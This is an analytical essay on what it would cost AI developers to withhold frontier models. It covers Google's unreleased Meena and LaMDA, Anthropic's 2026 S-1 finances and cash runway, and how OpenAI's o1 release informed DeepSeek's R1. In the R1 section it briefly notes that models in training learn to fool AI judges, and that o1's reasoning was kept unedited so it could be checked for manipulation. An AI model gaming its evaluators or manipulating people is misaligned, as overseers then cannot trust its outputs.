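In January 2020, a year after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, somewhat more than GPT-2, and was trained on over eight times as much text. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 86 percent for people and 56 percent for the best older chatbot. Google decided not to release even a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias.

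Its successor, LaMDA, which Google showed at a conference in May 2021, had up to 137 billion parameters. The public could not try LaMDA either until August 2022, when Google began letting people sign up for a few narrow demonstrations.

Google was worried about its reputation, not about revealing the technology to rivals, since it published papers on both systems. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small startup because people rely on its answers. Google also had less to gain from a chatbot than a startup did, because direct answers leave less room for search advertising.

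### What it cost Google to wait

Google got little feedback on its chatbots. To improve LaMDA, its researchers paid people to talk with it and collected fewer than 20,000 conversations, according to their 2022 paper. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days.

OpenAI had been learning from customers well before that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a paper of March 2022, describes how OpenAI took requests that people had sent through its API, had contractors write and rank answers to them, and trained GPT-3 on the results. The contractors preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, even though the new model was more than a hundred times smaller. Customers supplied only part of the benefit, since contractors wrote and ranked the answers. But OpenAI learned from the customers'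 requests what people wanted from a language model, and this work led to ChatGPT.

Google also lost Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. They wanted the public to be able to use their chatbot, but The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had turned them down more than once. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which offered chatbots to the public. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, nearly as much as SSI had raised by November 2025, to license Character.AI's technology and bring both of them back.

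SSI tries to avoid this problem by choosing people who don't mind obscurity. Gross told Reuters in 2024 that SSI looked for candidates interested in the work, not in "the scene" or "the hype". This may work for a few dozen people who knew the terms when they joined, but Google had thousands of researchers, many of whom had come expecting to publish and to see the public use what they built.

The largest loss was the chatbot market. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. It could move that quickly because it had already built the model, LaMDA, and ran Bard on a smaller version of it. By then many people thought of ChatGPT as the place to talk to an AI, and Google was catching up. The month before Bard opened, Alphabet had lost about $100 billion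 in market value in a day when reporters noticed a factual error in an advertisement for it.

Google could absorb all this and is still one of the leading developers. A company without an advertising business might not have survived the same mistake.

### Papers that had already spread the method

Withholding Meena and LaMDA did not protect a technical lead, because Google had already published their most important part, the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* described the design in June 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT on it a year later. By the time Google had a chatbot to withhold, anyone with enough computing power could train a similar model, and OpenAI was doing so.

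Google published its methods but kept its products secret, which is close to the worst combination for a company that wants to stay ahead. Its rivals got the research for free, while Google went without users who might have shown it what the research was good for. Publishing did help Google attract researchers and benefit from other people's improvements, but the eight people who wrote the transformer paper had all left the company by the end of 2023.

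Google then began to restrict publication. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told researchers that February to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023, and the new laboratory restricted publication further. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to current and former researchers, reported that the laboratory was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made approval harder to get. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

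Delaying publication by six months is a modest measure, but it costs much less than withholding a product, because Google can keep selling its models and collecting feedback while rivals wait for the research. The delay mainly hurts researchers, whose careers depend partly on publishing, and the Financial Times found that the policy had contributed to some departures. It also doesn't prevent rivals from learning by using the products.

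### Who else could pay

Funding from a parent company is the most proven alternative to revenue from customers. DeepMind relied on it for years after Google bought it in 2014. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. In 2020 it reported a small profit because other Alphabet companies paid it £826 million for its work.

Those payments suggest that a parent could fund a secret lead by using a withheld model throughout its own business, to design chips or run data centres more cheaply. The savings would help pay for the research without giving outsiders access to the model. In return, the parent will want the research to serve that business. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The merger two years later put DeepMind's researchers to work on models for Google's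 products. A parent will probably also want a release as soon as a competitor threatens its main source of income, as Google did within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

A state could fund such a project for longer. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and sold nothing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to build AGI. A government that wants AI for intelligence or defence does not need to release it publicly, and can punish leakers far more severely than a company can.

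A government funder would expect to use the model first and to have a say in who else may use it. It would probably also require security clearances, which many of the field's researchers could not get because they are foreign citizens. A developer that wanted its lead so that it could go slowly and finish its safety work might find that the government wanted the lead for something else, and by then the developer would have no customers whose revenue could replace the government's money.

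## Anthropic's accounts for 2026: what it would cost to stop selling

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has about 40 million customers to lose, while Safe Superintelligence has none. Anthropic revealed how much its customers pay on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the registration statement an American company must file before selling shares to the public. It amended the S-1 three times before its shares started trading on 19 November. The filing contains the fullest public accounts of any leading AI developer.

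If Anthropic had stopped selling on 30 September and kept training new models, its cash would have lasted a little over three years at the rate it was then spending on compute. But Anthropic had also signed contracts for far more compute than it was using, and paying for those would have used up its cash in about eighteen months.

### What customers paid and what the computers cost

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
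|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Most of these figures appear in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The first-quarter compute cost and operating loss come from subtracting later quarters' figures from totals for longer periods.

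Anthropic includes its research computers when it calculates revenue per dollar of compute, so the ratio isn't a profit margin on serving customers. When the ratio is above 1, sales cover the whole compute bill, including research.

The ratio fell in the third quarter because Anthropic had to buy capacity at short notice. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that half the quarter's compute, $5.0 billion, came under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Anthropic expects to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

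The expensive compute also helped turn an operating profit into a loss. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. But the loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, which required no cash in the quarter. Excluding those charges and the cost of shares given to staff, Anthropic made about $2.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

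The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less informative. Nearly all of it came from convertible notes and similar financing, which investors can exchange for shares. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though no money left the company.

Cash flow is a better guide to whether customers were paying for the research. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, so its customers were covering salaries, research and other operating costs.

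Most of that income would end the day Anthropic stopped selling. Usage charges made up 79 percent of revenue, and subscriptions made up the rest. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than one quarter's sales. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must keep paying its suppliers even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Many customers already use OpenAI's models as well, so Anthropic couldn't count on getting them back if it resumed sales.

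### How much cash it had

Published figures for Anthropic's cash differ by as much as $25 billion, mostly because people have counted different things on different dates:

- $122 billion was its cash and short-term investments in the first S-1, whose accounts ended on 30 June. This is the figure in Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.
- $131.9 billion was the same measure on 30 September, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments.
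- $146.6 billion is the September figure plus $14.8 billion that Anthropic could borrow under an existing credit line.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a figure of $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), just after the first filing. That is close to the September number, although the September accounts came out the following week.

The right starting figure for a company that stops selling on 30 September is $131.9 billion. The credit line is less dependable, since a bank might reconsider lending to a borrower that has just given up its income. Even in June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

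In November Anthropic nearly doubled it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public share sale had raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses.

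Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, worked out that $12.5 billion of this money replaced financing that Google and the chip maker AMD had already promised. The purchases still helped, because Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions attached to those promises.

The September cash and the November proceeds total about $249 billion, excluding what Anthropic earned and spent in between. It could hardly have raised the November money after announcing that it had stopped selling its models. A developer planning to withhold its models would do better to sell shares first, though that might create legal problems.

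### How long the cash would last

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. If it had kept spending at that rate with no revenue, $131.9 billion would have lasted 13 quarters, or until about the end of 2029. The June figure of $122 billion gives 12 quarters.

But a company trying to stay ahead is unlikely to hold its compute spending constant. If spending doubles every year, it rises by about 19 percent a quarter. Starting at $9.9 billion, quarterly spending rises to $11.7 billion, $13.9 billion and $16.6 billion over the next three quarters, and the total after seven quarters is $123 billion. On either cash figure, the money would then run out after about seven quarters, in the middle of 2028.

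Doubling compute spending every year would be a slowdown for Anthropic, whose compute bill almost tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Much of that growth was presumably to serve customers, so a company without customers could increase its spending more slowly. But it would be competing with developers whose budgets were rising with their sales.

If spending doubles every year, the proceeds of the share sale would nearly double the money available but add only about three quarters, because each quarter costs more than the one before. At that rate of growth, $249 billion would last 10 quarters, compared with 25 at constant spending.

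### Computers that no longer serve customers

So far this assumes that Anthropic keeps paying for the computers that served its customers. If it could give them up, its money would last longer, but it is hard to know how many there are.

Estimates for OpenAI give some idea of how much of an AI company's compute spending goes to inference. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 at about $7 billion, with $5 billion for research and $2 billion, or 29 percent, for inference. The 2026 company accounts that Gan cites imply a similar share, with at most 27 percent used for paying customers. Inference may have taken more of OpenAI's budget by late 2025, after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimated that running OpenAI's models cost $3.2 billion over four months, while research and development had cost about $5 billion in the four months before the release. Inference would then be nearly 40 percent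 of the combined total. Its share of compute spending alone would be higher, because the research figure includes salaries.

If inference for customers took 30 percent of Anthropic's compute, stopping it would save $3.0 billion a quarter, and $131.9 billion would last 19 quarters instead of 13. If it took 40 percent, the money would last 22 quarters.

Anthropic could probably give up this much capacity fairly soon. It was buying $5.0 billion of short-term compute a quarter, more than the $3.0 billion it would need to give up, and could let some of it expire while moving research onto its long-term machines. It can also leave its two agreements with SpaceX, which rents out computers with Nvidia chips. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of these agreements at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, which Anthropic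 can first give in January 2027 for one and in March for the other.

Staff cost much less than computers. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, but $1.1 billion of that was in shares, so it paid about $0.6 billion in cash. Adding that cash to the reduced compute bill of $6.9 billion shortens the runway from 19 quarters to about 17 and a half.

However, employees accept shares because they expect them to be worth something. If Anthropic's share price collapsed after it stopped selling, they might well want cash instead, and replacing all the shares with cash would shorten the runway to about 15 quarters. Even then, pay would be a fifth of the total. Other operating expenses came to roughly $4 billion in the quarter, but much of that presumably went on winning and serving customers and would stop when sales did.

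### Contracts that outlast the customers

The problem with this plan is that Anthropic buys most of its compute under long-term commitments. By 2 November it had committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half was due by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Google's cloud alone accounted for about $121.3 billion. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements with no fixed dollar amount.

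Anthropic could escape some of these commitments. About $213.8 billion was in arrangements that someone had a right to end or that depended on conditions not yet met, such as a supplier finding the money to build. The remaining $681.6 billion, or 76 percent of the total, is the closest estimate of what Anthropic could not cancel. Tully reached a similar proportion from the first filing, in which 70 percent of seven contracts worth $630 billion was "non-cancellable". Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers.

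Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The first year's payments average $17.7 billion a quarter, nearly twice Anthropic's recent quarterly spending. If the rest due by the end of 2030 is spread evenly, the average then rises to $29 billion a quarter.

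A company paying these bills out of $131.9 billion would have $61.2 billion left after a year, enough for about two more quarters. It would run out of money in spring 2028, even if it paid no salaries.

Cancelling contracts would help mostly after the first year, because only $4.3 billion of the terminable or conditional payments fell due in that year, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic avoided all of these payments, and the later ones would otherwise have come due by 2030, its bills after the first year would average about $13 billion a quarter and its cash would last nine quarters. That estimate is generous, because some of the payments surely fall due after 2030, and avoiding those would not save money before the cash ran out.

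| Compute spending after sales stop | $131.9 billion lasts | $249 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter rate | 13 quarters | 25 quarters |
| Third-quarter rate, less 30 percent for inference | 19 quarters | 36 quarters |
| Doubling every year | 7 quarters | 10 quarters |
| All contracted payments | 6 quarters | 10 quarters |

The contracts make the biggest difference. Anthropic signed them expecting to serve many more customers, and without those customers it would have to pay for a great deal of computing power that it might not need. It could use the extra machines for research or try to rent them out. Renting them out would bring in money without exposing any models, but the obvious tenants are its rivals.

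A project that planned from the start to keep its models secret would not sign contracts on this scale. It would also get less compute, probably at a higher price, because Anthropic got its cheaper capacity by making long commitments.

### Who would lend to it

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are willing to help it pay for compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) listed potential financing of $42 billion from the chip maker Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google has since bought shares, in November, which halved the amount it could still provide.

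If Anthropic stopped selling, lenders would presumably want much more protection against a default than they get now. In October, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic for $63 billion. Anthropic was taking in $17 billion a quarter at the time, and the lenders still got a promise from Broadcom to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

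Suppliers have reasons to keep a big customer going, and Nvidia has invested $5 billion in SSI, which has no sales. But Anthropic owes fourteen times that amount in a single year, and suppliers have other customers for their chips. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX would have good reason to do so if it doubted that Anthropic could pay.

Shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to resume sales. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of the seven directors, and the companies that bought shares privately in November got no general voting rights. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration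 Statement*, 2026).

So the founders and trustees could probably enforce a decision to withhold every model, at least until the money ran out, but they could not force investors to buy more shares. Investors might buy them anyway if they believed that Claude was more valuable for speeding up Anthropic's own research than for serving customers, but they would be taking a much bigger risk than they took in November.

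### One training run is cheap

The final training run of a frontier model costs far less than the tens of billions of dollars that the sums above might suggest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

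A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours. This estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour, and newer chips should make the run cheaper. Anthropic spent about $140 million on compute every day and a half in the third quarter.

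Almost any serious developer could afford such a run. SSI's $8 billion would pay for more than fifty of them. But SSI and other small projects can't afford all the work Anthropic does to decide which run to do. In 2024, OpenAI used about nine tenths of its research compute on things other than the final runs of released models, including experiments, failed runs and models it trained but decided not to release. The salaries of the people who designed the experiments are an additional cost.

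Kaplan also observed that better algorithms, rather than more compute, had accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. This may support Sutskever's bet at SSI that a secretive project can get by on clever people and a modest number of chips. But Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments. Training models efficiently saves money, but a developer seems to need a lot of computers to discover how to do it.

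A rival that learned how the model was trained could repeat the final training run for less than 2 percent of Anthropic's quarterly compute bill.

### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

If revenue from a model covers its development cost soon after release, a developer that withholds the model gives up the money for the next one. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) tested whether revenue from GPT-5 covered its development cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it as its leading model about four months later.

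Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in $6.1 billion over those months and spent $3.2 billion running the models, which left a gross profit of $2.9 billion. OpenAI also spent $2.2 billion on sales and marketing, $1.2 billion on staff and $0.2 billion on administration, so it lost about $0.7 billion even before counting the cost of developing GPT-5. It had spent roughly $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release, far more than the gross profit, so GPT-5 didn't earn back its cost while it was the leading model.

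This was partly because GPT-5 led for only a short time. A model loses value quickly once somebody offers a better one, so a developer has only a few months to recover its investment. The comparison may also make GPT-5 look less profitable than it was, since some of that research will have gone into later models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more optimistic argument in a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. He suggested treating each model as a separate business. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year, but by then the company is spending $1 billion on its successor. The company loses more money every year even though each model is profitable. GPT-5 does not fit this pattern on Epoch AI's numbers, but Anthropic's models in 2026 may well.

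Based on the GPT-5 figures, secrecy would have cost OpenAI surprisingly little. Had it sold nothing during those four months, it would have lost $6.1 billion in revenue but saved the $3.2 billion it spent on running the models and perhaps the $2.2 billion it spent on selling them, leaving it only about $0.7 billion worse off. Customers were funding very little of OpenAI's research in late 2025, and they probably helped the company mainly by giving investors a reason to keep putting money in.

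Anthropic's position a year later was different. If inference took 30 percent of its compute, Anthropic had $14 billion of its third-quarter revenue left after serving its customers, or about $10 billion if all its other operating expenses were also costs of selling. Either amount more than covered the remaining compute and the staff.

### Customers' money or investors' money

Investors paid for Anthropic's frontier training for years before customers did, and people who think secrecy is affordable can point to this. The company raised $124 million in 2021, when it had nothing to sell. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not offer one to the public until March 2023. In the first half of 2025, it still spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

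In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.77 from customers for every dollar it spent on compute, up from 58 cents in the same months of 2025.

Investors have put in far more than Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised by October and $131 billion still on hand, so the company had spent only about $10 billion of investors' money in five years. Sacra's lower estimate of the amount raised, about $125 billion, would make the amount spent even smaller. The September accounts, as reported in 东方财富网's Chinese news item *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), provide a rough check. Anthropic's accumulated losses were $156.2 billion, but $135.1 billion of that was the paper cost of convertible notes. The remaining $21 billion includes shares given to staff and other non-cash charges.

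Revenue since the start of 2025, by contrast, came to almost $38 billion. Most of Anthropic's spending has been recent, so customers have paid for most of it. Investors paid for the early models, when a frontier project was cheap enough for them to fund alone, and then supplied a reserve that Anthropic has hardly touched.

That reserve would make it possible to stop selling, but Anthropic has it largely because of its sales. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July 2026. SSI's famous founder raised billions without a product, but nobody has yet raised a hundred billion that way.

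### Keeping back only the newest model

Anthropic could keep its best model secret and still earn revenue by selling its older ones. In the third quarter, its operations brought in about $2.7 billion in cash. If holding back its newest model had halved its sales without reducing its inference costs, its operations would instead have used about $5.8 billion. At that rate, $131.9 billion would last almost six years.

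Anthropic might not lose half its sales right away. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a rough third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's newest one was impressive. Growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. Anthropic also had to cut prices and offer discounts, which took about $600 million off the increase. This is only mild evidence, because Anthropic was still releasing new models and nobody thought it was far behind.

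The contracts again make it difficult for Anthropic to withhold its best model. After the first year, its commitments average $29 billion a quarter, well above its third-quarter revenue. Williams estimated that its annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them. Maintaining current sales will not be enough, so Anthropic can withhold its best model for long only if customers buy more and more of its second-best model.

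## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: how a release shows rivals what works

Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if it stopped selling its models. The benefit would depend on how much rivals can learn from a model they can use but not copy. The best test so far is o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and kept the weights, the training method and nearly all of the model's reasoning secret. The Chinese developer DeepSeek caught up 130 days later with R1, and published its weights and training method.

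### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI explained that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. With training, o1 got better at breaking problems into steps, noticing its mistakes and trying a different approach.

OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used to train o1, and the other against the compute o1 used to reason about the problems. Both used a logarithmic scale for compute, and accuracy rose fairly steadily along it, so each doubling of compute raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the actual amounts of compute off the graphs.

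OpenAI also published scores. GPT-4o, its previous leading model, solved 9 percent of the AIME math problems on the first attempt, o1-preview solved 45 percent, and the finished o1, which customers could not use until December, solved 74 percent. About three months before rivals could try the finished model, they therefore knew how much the method had improved results.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. It listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding the full text, since rivals could have trained their own models on it. OpenAI also wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating people, which meant leaving the text unedited, and it did not want to show users unedited text. The announcement did include the full reasoning for a few problems, which was enough to show rivals what it looked like but far too little to train on.

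Without the weights or the hidden reasoning, rivals could still learn a good deal:

- Reinforcement learning could make a language model much better at reasoning. Before o1, a rival that put a lot of money into this might have been wasting it.
- More compute kept helping, so a rival whose first small run gave modest results could expect a larger one to do better.
- Customers could work out roughly what the reasoning cost to run. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that OpenAI billed customers for text they couldn't read, but the bill did tell them how much of it there was.
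- Some subjects gained far more than others. The improvement was large in mathematics, coding and science, whereas the people OpenAI asked to compare answers did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. Rivals could infer that they should start with problems whose answers a computer can check.

This information was valuable because progress sped up after o1-preview came out. Epoch AI measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

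### Why it helps to know that something works

A rival would pay for this information because it saves testing. Suppose a developer has ten ideas for making its model reason better, only one of which works, and each takes a month and $5 million to test. If the developer tests them in random order, it needs 5.5 tests on average, which cost $27.5 million. If a competitor's release has already shown which idea works, it needs one test.

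Real tests are less reliable than this, because a good idea can fail if the code has a bug or the model is too small. If the right idea fails half the time, the developer with ten ideas often has to go through the whole list again, and needs 15.5 tests on average, or more than a year of work. A developer that already knows which idea works can keep testing that one, and needs two tests on average.

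| Ideas still in the running | Tests needed if results are reliable | Tests needed if the right idea fails half the time | Cost in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 15.5 | $77.5 million |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | $25 million |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $10 million |

A developer with no example to follow may also give up. Suppose it initially saw an even chance that at least one of the ten ideas would work. After testing each idea once without success, it has spent $50 million and should now put that chance at only one in three. Many managers would stop there. A developer that has seen a competitor's model succeed knows that a solution exists and has good reason to continue.

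The middle row is probably closest to what DeepSeek faced, because OpenAI had named reinforcement learning without explaining how to do it. In the first version of its R1 paper, in January 2025, DeepSeek reported that two other approaches had failed. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other used a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. DeepSeek may have tried these before o1 came out, but either way, publishing the failures spared other developers the same tests.

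### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two models, both built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, an ordinary language model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, using no human examples of reasoning. They gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and rewarded it for correct answers, which a computer could check. They also rewarded it for keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer.

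The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. The researchers then calculated an "advantage" for each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be ones the model gets right only some of the time.

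The team did not use another AI model to judge this reasoning, because in long training runs the model being trained tends to find answers that fool the judge. They also left out mathematical proofs, which were too hard to check automatically.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work without being shown how, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as before.

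R1-Zero's answers were unpleasant to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct solutions that an earlier version had written. In a last round of reinforcement learning, they also rewarded it for being helpful and harmless.

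R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, against 79.2 percent for the December version of o1. The two were also nearly level in competitive programming, but R1 did worse on a test of obscure facts, answering 30 percent of the questions correctly compared with 47 percent for o1.

The training from R1-Zero to R1 took 147,000 hours of chip time, which Guo and colleagues priced at $294,000. DeepSeek first gave this figure in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the base model had cost about $6 million. Neither amount covers salaries or all the experiments. The excluded experiments include a trial on a smaller model that gave the team the confidence to train the large one. Still, the new stage cost only about a twentieth as much as the base model, so any developer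 with a good base model could afford it once it knew what to do.

DeepSeek could give R1 away because it did not need to make money from it. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng had also started, was paying for DeepSeek's research. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the time of the *Nature* paper.

### Whether DeepSeek found the method itself

DeepSeek had part of the method before OpenAI released o1-preview. Its researchers published the technique of comparing answers within a group in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The training data for V3-Base ends in July 2024, so they were probably also preparing that model before o1-preview came out. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, had little reason to flatter a competitor, but he wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

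But DeepSeek also seems to have learned from the release. In the first version of their paper, DeepSeek's researchers credited o1 as the first model to get better results from longer reasoning. They had gone seven months without showing a model like o1, then released a preview of R1 on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. The timing could be a coincidence, since they were also improving their base model during those months, but it is what one would expect if o1 led them to put more compute into a technique they already had.

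The outputs of OpenAI's models may also have helped DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not deliberately include such answers in the last phase of that training. In documents released with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying the outputs of other models, but OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation. The web data ended in July 2024, before o1-preview's release, and OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning. The older answers could therefore have improved DeepSeek's base model without showing it how o1 reasoned.

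DeepSeek's denial is self-interested, so the published method is better evidence. R1-Zero was trained by rewarding correct answers, which does not require anyone else's reasoning, and others can test whether the method works. Within a week of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reported a similar effect in a small model they had trained on a number puzzle for less than $30. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

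The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek developed the method largely on its own and decided to scale it up because of o1. If so, hiding o1's raw reasoning did little to stop DeepSeek, although it may have stopped less skilled rivals.

### How long rivals take to catch up

The 130-day figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the paper counts the days between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For R1, the count starts at o1-preview's release. The finished o1, which R1 roughly matched in mathematics, had reached OpenAI's API only 34 days before R1.

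Catch-up times have not changed dramatically since then. Raschka found a lag of 95 days for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, and 64 days for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November.

Other estimates from 2026 use different measures. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI has also used to compare Chinese and American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. Its performance was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, according to Digital Today (2026).

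| Models trailing the leaders | Yardstick | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months |
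| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's nine benchmarks | 8 months |

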